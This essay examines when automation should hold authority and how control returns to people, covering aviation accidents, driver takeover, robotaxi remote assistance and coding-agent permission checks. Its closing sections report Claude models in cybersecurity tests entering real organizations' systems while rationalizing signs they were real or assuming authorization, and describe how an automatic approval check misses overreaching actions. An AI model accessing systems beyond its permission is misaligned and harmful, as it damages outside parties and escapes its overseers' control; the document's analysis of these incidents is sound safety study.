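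AFRL also estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 percent of these ground crashes. Confirming this projection would require a count of saves and a matching count of crashes that the system should have prevented but did not. AFRL does not give the second count, or a count of unnecessary pull-ups in service. In testing, which ended in 2010, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. That record is still compatible with a true failure rate of about one in 560 recoveries. Despite the clean test record, Air & Space Forces Magazine mentions continuing work to fix problems found in the field.

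### When a machine should have the final say

TCAS and Auto GCAS share five features that make their authority easier to accept.

- *A narrow task.* TCAS advises a vertical maneuver, and Auto GCAS recovers from a dive. Neither chooses the destination or the mission.
- *A shared and testable goal.* Pilots and controllers all want to avoid a collision, and engineers can measure whether the aircraft missed each other or the ground.
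- *A fixed trigger.* The system acts on conditions that its designers set in advance, without having to persuade anyone that it knows best.
- *A short duration.* The emergency usually lasts seconds, or at most a minute or so.
- *Automatic return.* The end of the danger ends the system's authority. With TCAS, the crew complete the return by going back to their clearance, while Auto GCAS releases the controls itself.

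These systems return control to the pilot after the immediate danger has passed, which makes the handover easier than when automation disconnects and leaves the pilot with an unsolved problem.

The strongest argument for giving such systems final authority is that hesitation can do far more harm than a false alarm. An unnecessary climb takes an airliner a few hundred feet off its assigned altitude, and an unnecessary pull-up may spoil a fighter's attack, but ignoring a correct warning can kill everyone aboard. People also have too little time to compare evidence, and the machine measures what matters most.

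The argument weakens when the machine's information is incomplete. TCAS cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder, and an unnecessary climb is more serious if such an aircraft is above. An error in a terrain map could also cause Auto GCAS to respond incorrectly. Exceptions and overrides are useful in these cases, but an exception that pilots invoke whenever they have doubts would bring back the confusion of Überlingen.

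### MCAS, a narrow system without the safeguards

The Boeing 737 MAX also had an automatic system that took control briefly and for a narrow purpose. The aircraft's engines were larger and mounted farther forward than those on older 737s, which changed how it handled when its nose was high relative to the oncoming air. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, which moved the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down.

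On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 indicated that the nose was much too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than twenty times, and the pilots repeatedly countered the system before the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. On March 10, 2019, another false reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, and 157 people died.

MCAS had a narrow task and a fixed trigger, but the trigger relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. During development, Boeing also widened the task by extending MCAS to lower speeds and letting it move the stabilizer much farther. After these changes, a false activation near the ground could be as deadly as the danger MCAS was meant to prevent, which removed the best reason for letting a machine act first.

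The pilots and MCAS had no shared goal that the crew could check. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, so the Lion Air crew did not know what was moving the stabilizer or why, and it looked to them like a fault. Engineers could test whether MCAS produced the handling they wanted, but MCAS did not check whether pushing the nose down brought the aircraft closer to the ground.

MCAS also had no reliable limit on how long it could act, and it did not reliably return control to the pilots. Each push lasted no more than about ten seconds, but MCAS could start again five seconds after the pilots stopped correcting it. It was designed to undo its adjustment when the nose came down, but the faulty sensor kept indicating that the nose was high. Auto GCAS can also act repeatedly, but each time it moves the aircraft away from the ground, and a conscious pilot can override it with one switch.

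Pilots could stop MCAS by cutting electrical power to the stabilizer's motor, but they then had to turn a wheel by hand to bring the stabilizer back. The Ethiopian crew cut the power, but at high speed the forces on the tail made the wheel too hard to turn, so using their authority to stop MCAS did not give them back control of the aircraft. They turned the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

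Boeing's redesign, which the US Federal Aviation Administration approved in November 2020, compares both sensors and disables MCAS if they disagree. MCAS can now act only once each time the nose rises too high, and it can never push harder than the pilots can counter by pulling back on the control column.

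## Air France 447 and automated cars: returning control to people at short notice

Auto GCAS returns a fighter to its pilot once the jet is clear of the ground, but the autopilot on Air France Flight 447 handed over control at the start of the trouble. It disconnected over the Atlantic in the early hours of June 1, 2009, because its airspeed readings no longer agreed. Two surprised copilots then had to fly the airliner by hand at 35,000 feet, at night and in cloud. Within a minute they had begun to stall it, meaning that the wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people aboard.

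### From the disconnection to the sea

The flight was an Airbus A330 from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. It carried an extra copilot so that the pilots could take turns resting, and the captain had left the cockpit about eight minutes earlier. The copilot in the right-hand seat was flying, and the one on the left was monitoring. Ice crystals then probably blocked the Pitot probes, small external tubes used to measure airspeed. The French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, reconstructed what followed from the flight recorders, which searchers recovered from the seabed 23 months after the crash.

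| Time after disconnection | The crew | The aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | The flying copilot says "I have the controls" and pulls the nose up | Autopilot and automatic thrust disconnect, and the aircraft rolls right |
| 0:05 | | A stall warning sounds for three seconds |
| 0:11 | The monitoring copilot says "we've lost the speeds", and soon asks several times for a descent | The aircraft climbs steeply |
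| 0:46 | The flying copilot sets full thrust and raises the nose again | The stall warning returns and sounds for 54 seconds |
| 1:32 | The monitoring copilot takes the controls, and his colleague takes them back almost at once | The aircraft has passed its highest point, about 38,000 feet |
| 1:37 | The captain returns | It is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute, and the stall warning soon stops |
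| 3:42 | Both copilots move their control sticks at the same time | |
| 4:23 | | It hits the sea |

The original fault, incorrect airspeed readings, lasted 29 seconds on the left-hand display and at most 61 seconds on the right-hand one. Even without the autopilot, the flight computers would have kept the aircraft nearly level if nobody had pushed or pulled on the stick, so the pilots mainly needed to correct the roll gently. Instead, the copilot who was flying made large stick movements, and the aircraft climbed and lost speed. BEA attributes his first pull to surprise but can only suggest reasons why he kept pulling. He had wanted to climb before the autopilot disconnected, and may have carried out that plan without quite meaning to.

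### What the pilots needed to know

When control passed to them, the pilots needed to know that the airspeed readings had failed and that almost everything else still worked. The procedure for this fault was to set a suitable nose angle and engine power. They also needed to know that the flight computers had switched to a backup mode called alternate law, in which the aircraft no longer prevents a pilot from stalling it, and that normal cruising flight at 35,000 feet leaves little margin before a stall.

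The computers had detected that the airspeeds disagreed, but no cockpit message gave this as the cause. The messages listed consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust, and replaced each other quickly. One message showed a maximum speed without a minimum, which BEA thinks could have made the crew fear flying too fast. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds. The flight director, a pair of crossed bars that shows a pilot where to point the nose, disappeared and came back. Just before the long stall warning, it indicated a climb.

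The stall warning was even more misleading. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the measured angle of the wings to the air as invalid, and the warning stopped. If the flying copilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the readings became valid and the warning started again, whereas raising the nose stopped it. BEA found that at least twice he apparently responded to the returning warning by raising the nose. The pilots had no display of the wings' angle to the air.

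Both copilots noticed the speed problem within seconds, but neither called for the procedure. They had practiced it in a simulator some months earlier, in a scenario without so many messages. Neither had trained to fly by hand at high altitude. They had practiced stalls at around 10,000 feet, expecting the warning and with their response prepared.

Other crews had lost their airspeed readings in cruise before, and BEA found that they never carried out the emergency maneuver either. Almost all who heard a stall warning considered it irrelevant. Because those flights stayed close to their intended paths, the airline, the manufacturer and the authorities concluded that the procedure kept the risk under control, even though the crews had not used it. The good accident record hid how often this safeguard had failed, as it did with the setting errors that carrier crews corrected and nobody recorded.

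### Who had control

The captain had implied that the less experienced copilot was in charge, but never said so in front of both men. The other copilot, in the left seat, had flown 4,479 hours on this type of aircraft, more than the captain, and held a management post at the airline's operations center. According to BEA, the cockpit hierarchy inverted after the autopilot disconnected, and this copilot gradually began to lead although nobody formally transferred command.

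Leadership had therefore moved toward expertise, as it does on a carrier deck, but the less experienced copilot was still flying. His colleague correctly told him to descend, in instructions that BEA calls imprecise but sufficient for the moment. The flying copilot agreed and lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb. The monitoring copilot probably took this as a sign that his colleague would finish the correction, and went back to looking for the fault. He couldn't easily see his colleague's movements of the small sidestick, especially at night.

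The captain had undisputed authority to take over when he came back, but unlike a trauma attending at the bedside, he had not been watching during the crucial 97 seconds. His copilots told him they had lost control and had "tried everything", and the stall warning kept stopping and starting. BEA thinks that by about two minutes after the autopilot disconnection, only an extremely purposeful crew with a good understanding of the situation could perhaps have saved the aircraft.

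In May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter, overturning a 2023 acquittal, and fined each €225,000, the maximum. Both companies had blamed pilot error (Arab News, *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter*, 2026). According to Airways' *Air France, Airbus found guilty in AF447 crash*, the court said the companies should have dealt sooner with known risks, including probe icing and inadequate training. Airbus is appealing to France's highest court and objects that the ruling contradicts the public prosecutor's submissions (Airbus, 2026). BEA does not assign blame, but it thought other crews could well have ignored the first stall warning too, which makes it hard to attribute the accident to two bad pilots.

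### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) had described this kind of failure a quarter of a century earlier, mainly in industrial plants. Designers tend to regard human operators as unreliable, so they automate as much as they can. Operators keep the tasks that designers can't automate, and must take over when the automation fails. By then something is usually wrong with the plant, so they need more skill than normal, but the automation has left them with less practice.

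Without practice, operators lose the timing and fine adjustment that physical control requires, so a former expert may overcorrect and make the process oscillate. They also find it harder to recall knowledge they rarely use. Operators need a current picture of the plant as well, which takes time to build. Bainbridge notes that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to act at once can't do this and must decide on very little information.

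Having a person monitor the automation does not solve the problem. Even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. The same weakness affects programmers who approve one software command after another. An automatic alarm can replace the human monitor, but then someone must notice if the alarm fails. If engineers installed the computer because it decides better and faster than a person, the person also can't check each decision in real time. Automation can even hide a developing fault by correcting for it until the automation can no longer compensate.

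Bainbridge proposed that a system should shut down automatically after a failure if shutting down is simple and cheap. If the process has to keep running, as in an aircraft, thoroughly practiced responses can give the operator time to think. Only an automatic response is fast enough when a failure develops within seconds. If engineers can't make that response reliable and the consequences would be unacceptable, they shouldn't build the plant. Bainbridge also recommended that operators control the process by hand for part of each shift or practice on a simulator. The most successful automation may need the most spending on training, because its operators rarely intervene.

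Flight 447 fits most of this argument, except that the copilots had never properly learned to fly by hand at high altitude, so a refresher course would have had little to restore. Bainbridge foresaw this problem too, warning that the first automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them manually, and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills.

Later experiments generally support Bainbridge. The National Academies' research review *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes a "lumberjack effect", in which more automation improves results while it works but can make them worse when it fails. Regular periods of manual work help people keep their skills and stay engaged. Sharing each task between person and machine keeps people better informed than full automation does, but usually not well enough to remove the problem. The review also suggests letting people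 choose when the level of automation changes so they can prepare, although a very busy operator may not have time to make the change.

### Skill loss in colonoscopy

Recent evidence of skill loss comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer, and AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen. Budzyń et al. (2025) asked whether doctors who regularly used such a system became worse at finding adenomas without it. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before four Polish centers introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. The study covered 1,443 colonoscopies by 19 doctors, each of whom had already done more than 2,000.

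Before the centers introduced AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients. Afterwards, when working without it, they found one in 22.4 percent. HMP Global Learning Network's *AI exposure may reduce polyp detection skills* gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for this drop, so the true change could be much smaller or larger than six points. Exposure to AI was still associated with lower detection after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

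The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time. According to The Decoder, it involved only one AI system and highly experienced doctors. Venet Osmani, who studies clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the centers did many more colonoscopies after AI arrived, 1,382 compared with 795, so tired or hurried doctors might explain some of the drop. Nobody randomly chose which patients would be examined without AI, and those patients may have differed in ways not reflected in their age and sex.

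Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over 2,000 procedures. The researchers told GI & Hepatology News that the result points to "a genuine change in behavior". The doctors may still have been able to recognize an adenoma but have searched less carefully because they were used to a computer marking it. Such a habit might be easier to reverse than lost knowledge, but it does the same harm when the system is switched off. A trial that randomly assigned some doctors to regular sessions without AI could test whether practice prevents the decline.

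### Intervening too early or too late

The Air France pilots could not choose when to take over, but a supervisor who may step in at any time has to decide when to do so. *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, a 1999 paper by Dekker and Woods, showed how difficult that decision can be. It examined free flight, a proposal to let airliners choose their own routes and have air traffic controllers step in only for exceptions. Roberts had also found management by exception in high-reliability organizations, but those managers watched people working nearby.

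Four controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher worked through an imagined incident using still pictures of a radar screen. An aircraft had lost its radio and altitude reporting just after its pilot reported starting to climb, and a wave of other traffic was about to cross its path. One controller proposed taking charge of all the incoming aircraft, but another said this would be "a mad scramble". Asking every pilot to announce each maneuver would have swamped the controller with messages. Taking over only the nearest aircraft would have left controlled and uncontrolled traffic in the same airspace. A general warning seemed of little use because nobody knew where the silent aircraft was going. One controller finally asked whether they had to do anything.

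A controller who intervenes early doesn't yet know which aircraft are in danger, so they must restrict many of them on weak evidence. Waiting makes it clearer which aircraft are in danger, but the controller then has very little time to give those few detailed instructions. Experience may not help much, because an early intervention removes the evidence of whether it was needed. Controllers may gradually wait longer until a close call frightens them into intervening early again.

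The study had only six participants and no time limit, so it is more useful for explaining the dilemma than for estimating how often controllers would choose badly. It also applies less to people who can intervene with little disruption, as trauma attendings can. A controller who took over dozens of aircraft would disrupt traffic for hours and could not hand them all back a minute later.

Dekker and Woods argue that automatic alarms do not remove the dilemma, because the designer who sets the threshold has to choose in advance between too early and too late. They prefer automation that continuously shows how much it is compensating to keep things steady, so that the supervisor can ask about a growing problem before it becomes an emergency. This is good advice for problems that build up slowly, but it would have done little for Flight 447, where the first disturbance in the airspeed readings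 came about one second before the autopilot disconnected.

### Cars that ask the driver to take over

Drivers face a similar problem with much less training than pilots. Most driver assistance on sale requires the driver to watch the road constantly. A few systems let the driver look away until the car issues a takeover request, a signal to resume driving. *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of how quickly people respond. The average was about 2.7 seconds, but averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to nearly 20 seconds. People took longer when they were holding a device or looking away from the road, and responded faster when the situation was urgent.

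People also take longer when they don't have to hurry. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 people in a driving simulator to resume control when there was no emergency, and they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. The spread matters more than the average because a car that gives a typical driver enough time can still give slower drivers too little.

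These times are also a poor measure of whether the driver understands the road. A driver can grab the wheel in two seconds but need much longer to work out which lane is closing and what the truck behind is doing. Judged by speed alone, the Air France copilot's takeover was excellent, since he said almost at once that he had the controls.

UN Regulation 157 sets rules for cars that can drive themselves in a motorway lane while the driver does something else. It originally limited these systems to 60 kilometers an hour, and an amendment that took effect in 2023 raised the limit to 130. The driver must stay in the seat with the belt fastened, and the car must keep checking that the driver is available, for instance by monitoring eye closure and movement. A transfer of control then works as follows:

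1. The car issues a transition demand, the regulation's term for a takeover request, and keeps driving. For an event it knows about in advance, such as the end of the motorway, it must ask early enough to stop first if the driver doesn't respond.
2. If the driver does not react, the warnings become stronger within four seconds.
3. The driver can take over at any point by steering or braking deliberately.
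4. If the driver still hasn't taken over after ten seconds, the car may begin a "minimum risk maneuver". It switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking no harder than 4 meters per second squared.

After a severe failure, the car may begin to stop at once, without waiting ten seconds. It must also brake or steer by itself if a collision is imminent.

At 130 kilometers an hour, a car travels about 360 meters in ten seconds and needs roughly another 160 meters to stop at that rate of braking. Ten seconds would be enough for most drivers in the experiments, but not for the slowest in Eriksson and Stanton's. Those drivers depend on the fallback, which follows Bainbridge's advice to shut down automatically where possible. This is possible for a car, unlike an airliner in flight, but a car stopped in a motorway lane is still in danger, though less than one moving with nobody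 in control.

The regulation also depends on the car detecting its own limits, which the software in an Uber test car failed to do in Tempe, Arizona, on March 18, 2018. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel to supervise, when it struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The NTSB found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict where she was going.

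The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second pause at this point to keep false alarms from causing hard braking. The operator therefore heard an alert only 0.2 seconds before impact, less than a tenth of the average takeover time in the simulator studies.

The operator had been looking at a phone, and the NTSB named the failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to react. It also criticized Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about the complacency that automation encourages. Uber had recently reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one, so one person had to do alone the kind of monitoring that Bainbridge thought people could not keep up. The designers of the pause had resolved Dekker and Woods's dilemma in favor of acting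 late, which left the operator no time to compensate.

### Driverless taxis that ask for advice

Driverless taxis avoid sudden handovers by keeping control in the car. When a Waymo taxi encounters something confusing, such as a blocked lane, it can send a question to a remote assistant, who looks at the scene and may suggest a path. The car keeps driving while it waits, and can reject the answer. Waymo described this arrangement in a February 2026 letter to Edward Markey, a US senator from Massachusetts who had asked seven companies how much their vehicles depend on people. Senator Markey's office (2026) published the letter along with others from the companies.

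About 70 assistants are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), or one for every 43 cars, although not all the cars will be on the road at once. Around half of the assistants work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. A more experienced team, all in the United States, deals with collisions and the police. Each assistant answers a question, usually within seconds, and then returns to a pool to wait for the next one, rather than watching a particular car.

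Waymo said the typical one-way delay in the connection was 150 milliseconds for its American centers and 250 for those abroad. It had never used remote driving, though it has a tool for prompting a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, which it had used only in training. Tesla lets its remote operators drive a car directly at up to 10 miles an hour, but only as a last resort and after taking control when the car is stationary or barely moving.

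Senator Markey's office complains in *Remote Back Seat Operators* that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their assistants intervene. Waymo called the figures a trade secret and said its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests for help before an assistant answers. The companies that gave average delays reported between about 100 and 300 milliseconds, and May Mobility reported a worst case of 500. Markey's office argues that every millisecond counts when a car needs guidance in a dangerous situation, and notes that no federal standard limits the delay.

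The refusal to publish intervention rates is a more serious problem than the delays. Delay is dangerous when a person is steering, but Waymo's assistants aren't supposed to prevent collisions, and an extra tenth of a second adds little to an exchange that takes several seconds. Bad advice can do more harm than a short delay. Markey's office cites an NTSB investigation of a case in which a remote assistant gave a Waymo car incorrect information and the car then illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. The car was allowed to reject the advice but followed it, although every company had assured the senator that its vehicles would ignore dangerous guidance.

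The assistant also depends on the car to request help. Dekker and Woods distinguish between a disturbance on the road and a failure to handle it well, and say that a good supervisor actively looks for the second. Waymo's assistants can't do this, because they see a car only after its software has detected its own uncertainty. If the software is wrong but registers no uncertainty, it doesn't send a request. Uber's car in Tempe kept changing its classification of Herzberg, but those changes never triggered a request for the operator's help.

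Koopman (2026), a critic of the industry, argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that all robotaxis in effect have remote drivers. "Drivers" is a stretch, since Waymo's assistants neither steer nor brake, but Koopman is right that what matters is the safety of the car and the assistant together. Waymo reports that its cars had 90 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same areas over its first 127 million driverless miles. The assistants were available throughout those miles, and nobody outside the company can tell how much of the record depends on them without knowing the rate of requests for help.

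## Coding agents: approving, interrupting and stopping

A coding agent that asks its user for permission normally has to wait for an answer, whereas a Waymo car that asks a remote assistant for advice keeps driving and may reject the advice. The coding agent's user therefore seems to have more control than the remote assistant, but only if the user reads the request. Studies from 2026 suggest that many people barely read these requests.

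### How control passes

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a coding agent as an AI model working in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as editing a file or running a command. Software called the harness carries out the action and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next action. The loop continues until the model submits its work or something ends the run. One instruction can therefore set off dozens of actions that the user never specified.

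Control can pass between the user and the agent at four points:

- *Plan approval.* The agent describes what it intends to do, and the user accepts, changes or rejects the plan.
- *Permission for an action.* The agent pauses before a particular command, and the user allows or refuses it.
- *Interruption.* The user stops the agent while it is working, often to redirect it.
- *A question from the agent.* The agent stops because it lacks a fact or a decision that the user can supply.

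An interruption is the only one of these that requires the user to be watching. In the other cases the agent stops by itself.

*On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 22 agent systems and separated interruption from takeover, in which the user starts doing the work directly. It also points out that a clean stop has to deal with whatever the agent is in the middle of doing. The system might abort or finish the current step, and it may need a way to undo earlier ones. For example, an agent that stops halfway through moving a database could leave some records in each place.

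Programmers can usually restore earlier versions of their code, so many mistakes are easy to reverse. But an agent can delete data by running a command, or expose a password by reading a file, without leaving a trace in the finished code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats reviewing an agent's code and approving its actions as separate tasks.

### Who makes which decisions

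The largest usage studies come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code. Its *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or the agent. Users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only about 20 percent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. Fire departments divide decisions in a similar way when the commander sets the objective and a chemical specialist decides how to approach a leaking tank.

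The agent took about five actions per instruction in a typical novice session and about twelve in a typical expert one. Expertise here meant command of the task, so an accountant who knew exactly which rules a script had to enforce could count as an expert without knowing the programming language. Surgeons in the trauma unit delegate more to juniors who have earned their trust, whereas in these sessions the agent did more when the person delegating was more skilled, perhaps because a precise instruction leaves less to clarify.

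Much of that gap probably has other causes. After Anthropic adjusted for the type and value of the work, the user's occupation, the month and the model, each step up a five-level expertise scale went with about 9 percent more actions, or only about 40 percent more from bottom to top. The model also rated expertise partly by how precisely users gave directions, so the study did not measure expertise independently of the instructions. It also left out non-interactive use, a substantial share of activity, in which nobody is there to make decisions along the way.

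Anthropic's earlier study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), examined how supervision changes with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with fully automatic approval about 20 percent of the time. By 750 sessions, they did so more than 40 percent of the time. The study also measured interruptions per turn, where a turn is the agent's work between a user's instruction and its next stop. People with around 10 sessions interrupted 5 percent of turns, and more experienced users interrupted about 9 percent. Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

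That is plausible, but the figures don't show that experienced users correct the agent more often overall. Someone who approves every action can refuse a bad one, so they seldom need to interrupt. Once they switch to automatic approval, they have to interrupt instead, so their total corrections could have gone up or down. Some interruptions also have little to do with oversight. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, Claude classified 32 percent as supplying missing technical context or corrections and 17 percent as responses to an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7 percent, the user had already received enough help. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, and that new users approved actions manually partly because that was the default at the time.

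### A test of human approval

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode, an automatic permission check, the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment comparing the check with human reviewers.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew the study was evaluating them but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran when a tester approved the request.

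The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6 percent. The automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that the check had allowed. Using both would therefore have blocked 943 commands and let 110 through.

Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after they had seen 50 or more requests. This decline fits Bainbridge's warning about human monitors. But fatigue cannot be the whole explanation, because testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session. Some may not have understood the command or may have assumed from the start that the requests were a formality.

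Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission requests and reject 39 percent of plans. The 97 percent is hard to interpret alone, because most commands are harmless and, as Aghion and Tirole noted, a low refusal rate is ambiguous. The contrast with plans is more informative, because a plan concerns what the user wants, which the user knows better than the agent. Permission requests can arrive hundreds of times a day and concern technical details that the user has mostly left to the agent. Users seem to veto more when they have relevant knowledge, although some rejected plans may have needed only small changes.

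Even a careful reader can't always tell what approving a request would do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request was uninformative (some reports involved both). For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run.

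Anthropic has a stake in the experiment's result because it sells the agent, benefits if people let the agent work uninterrupted, and built the check that performed best. The main comparison also leaves out false alarms, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. This omission matters little, because in an earlier test the check wrongly blocked only 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees.

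A more serious objection is that the testers worked in an environment built for the study, where they had nothing of their own at risk. A programmer whose own database was at risk would probably refuse more than 13.6 percent of dangerous commands. Still, developers with real projects also admit to approving actions carelessly. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents or concerning practices did this more often than those who did not. The respondents were not a representative sample, and the survey doesn't show how many dangerous commands they would have caught.

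Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so those who approved manually may have been doing riskier work, and a model graded the harm. Overall, the evidence makes a good case that routine approval by a typical user is a weak safeguard, but it is weak evidence of how well a careful engineer would judge a few important requests.

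### The automatic check and the return to manual approval

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the check works. Low-risk actions, such as reading files or editing them inside the project, go ahead without it. For other actions, a separate model checks the proposed action against the user's messages to determine whether the user authorized it. This model does not receive the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve something it shouldn't. A fast first pass flags anything doubtful, and a slower second pass reconsiders the flagged actions.

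In an early test, the check let through 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had authorized. A user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed set of changes has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The check may predict a command's effects better than the user can, but only the user can say what they meant to allow. Anthropic warns that auto mode does not replace careful human review of "high-stakes infrastructure".

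A blocked action does not immediately return control to the user:

1. The check blocks the action and tells the agent why.
2. The agent looks for a safer way to continue, or asks the user to approve the action.
3. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.
4. If the agent is running without a user present, the run ends.

Like the Air France autopilot, the agent returns control when something has gone wrong, and the person receiving it may not have followed the last hour of work. The agent can wait, though, so its user can spend twenty minutes reading what happened before deciding, which the pilots could not do. But the user then goes back to approving requests, a task the testers did badly. A request that follows three blocks is unusual and might get more attention than the fiftieth routine one, but the experiment did not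 test this. The rule also counts only blocks, so it does nothing about a dangerous action that the check mistakenly allows.

The check is designed never to approve some actions, such as sending private code or passwords outside the organization. Users who want to take these actions have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. They keep the formal authority to decide, but cannot exercise it by clicking "approve" out of habit.

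### Test runs that reached real systems

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs and reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had entered the real systems of three outside organizations. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident and published a longer analysis.

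In each test, the model had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The prompts also didn't specify which systems belonged to the exercise. The runs involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, and the models encountered considerable evidence that they had reached real systems.

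| Model | How its written reasoning treated the outside systems | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognized a real company but assumed that it was part of the exercise | The company's system stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Noticed signs of the real internet, then explained them as an elaborate simulation | The session timed out |
| An internal research model | Ran tests and wrongly concluded that it was in a replica of the internet | The model later recognized a real company and stopped attacking it |
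| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Treated outside machines as part of the exercise | The model used up its allowance of text |

Mythos 5 could recognize the evidence that the system was real. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each result it had received during the incident, without the surrounding history. The copies judged 79 percent of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly identified such signs in only about 1 percent of its actions. This resembles the momentum that Barton and Sutcliffe described on fire lines.

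In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, and it found the research model's unprompted stop encouraging. By September it blamed biased reasoning and recklessness as well as the faulty setup. It had also replayed the research model's run from just before the stop. The model stopped again within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of replays, so the original decision may have been luck. Anthropic cautions that replays cannot perfectly reproduce the original conditions. METR, an independent AI evaluator, has agreed to investigate the incidents separately.

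### What a duty to stop would have required

The models had nothing like the carrier sailor's duty to halt flight operations, although stopping would have been much less disruptive for them. No aircraft were waiting to land, and only a test would have been left unfinished. Anthropic replayed the records with parts changed, and the results suggest what such a duty would have to include.

A rule for stopping would have to apply as soon as there was reasonable doubt about whether the systems were simulated. Stronger hints that they were real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention the possibility but not noticeably more likely to stop. It abandoned its original route only when told unambiguously that it was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to carry out the same plan in 22 percent of replays. A rule that required certainty would have been useless, because nobody was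 there to tell the model this.

A model can also recognize that a system is real and still wrongly assume it has permission to access it, as Opus 4.7 did with a company's system. It said yes 75 percent of the time when asked whether it was authorized, but when asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's system, it conceded every time that its actions were not permitted. A model with a duty to stop should therefore have to identify who gave permission before it continues. Opus 4.7 left the company's system alone when a message in the replays plainly prohibited access.

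The model also needs a working way to stop. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task when it could no longer reach the target, but the command failed because of another configuration error. It tried seven more times during the run, and in the meantime it entered an outside organization's system. Anthropic tested an explicit exit with the research model, adding instructions that allowed it to end the task without penalty if the environment had failed and it gave a valid reason. The model then quit in every replay within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. When the replay started later, while the model was already debating whether its surroundings were real, it quit within ten turns only 40 percent of the time. As with firefighters who turn down an assignment, stopping was easier before the work had gone far.

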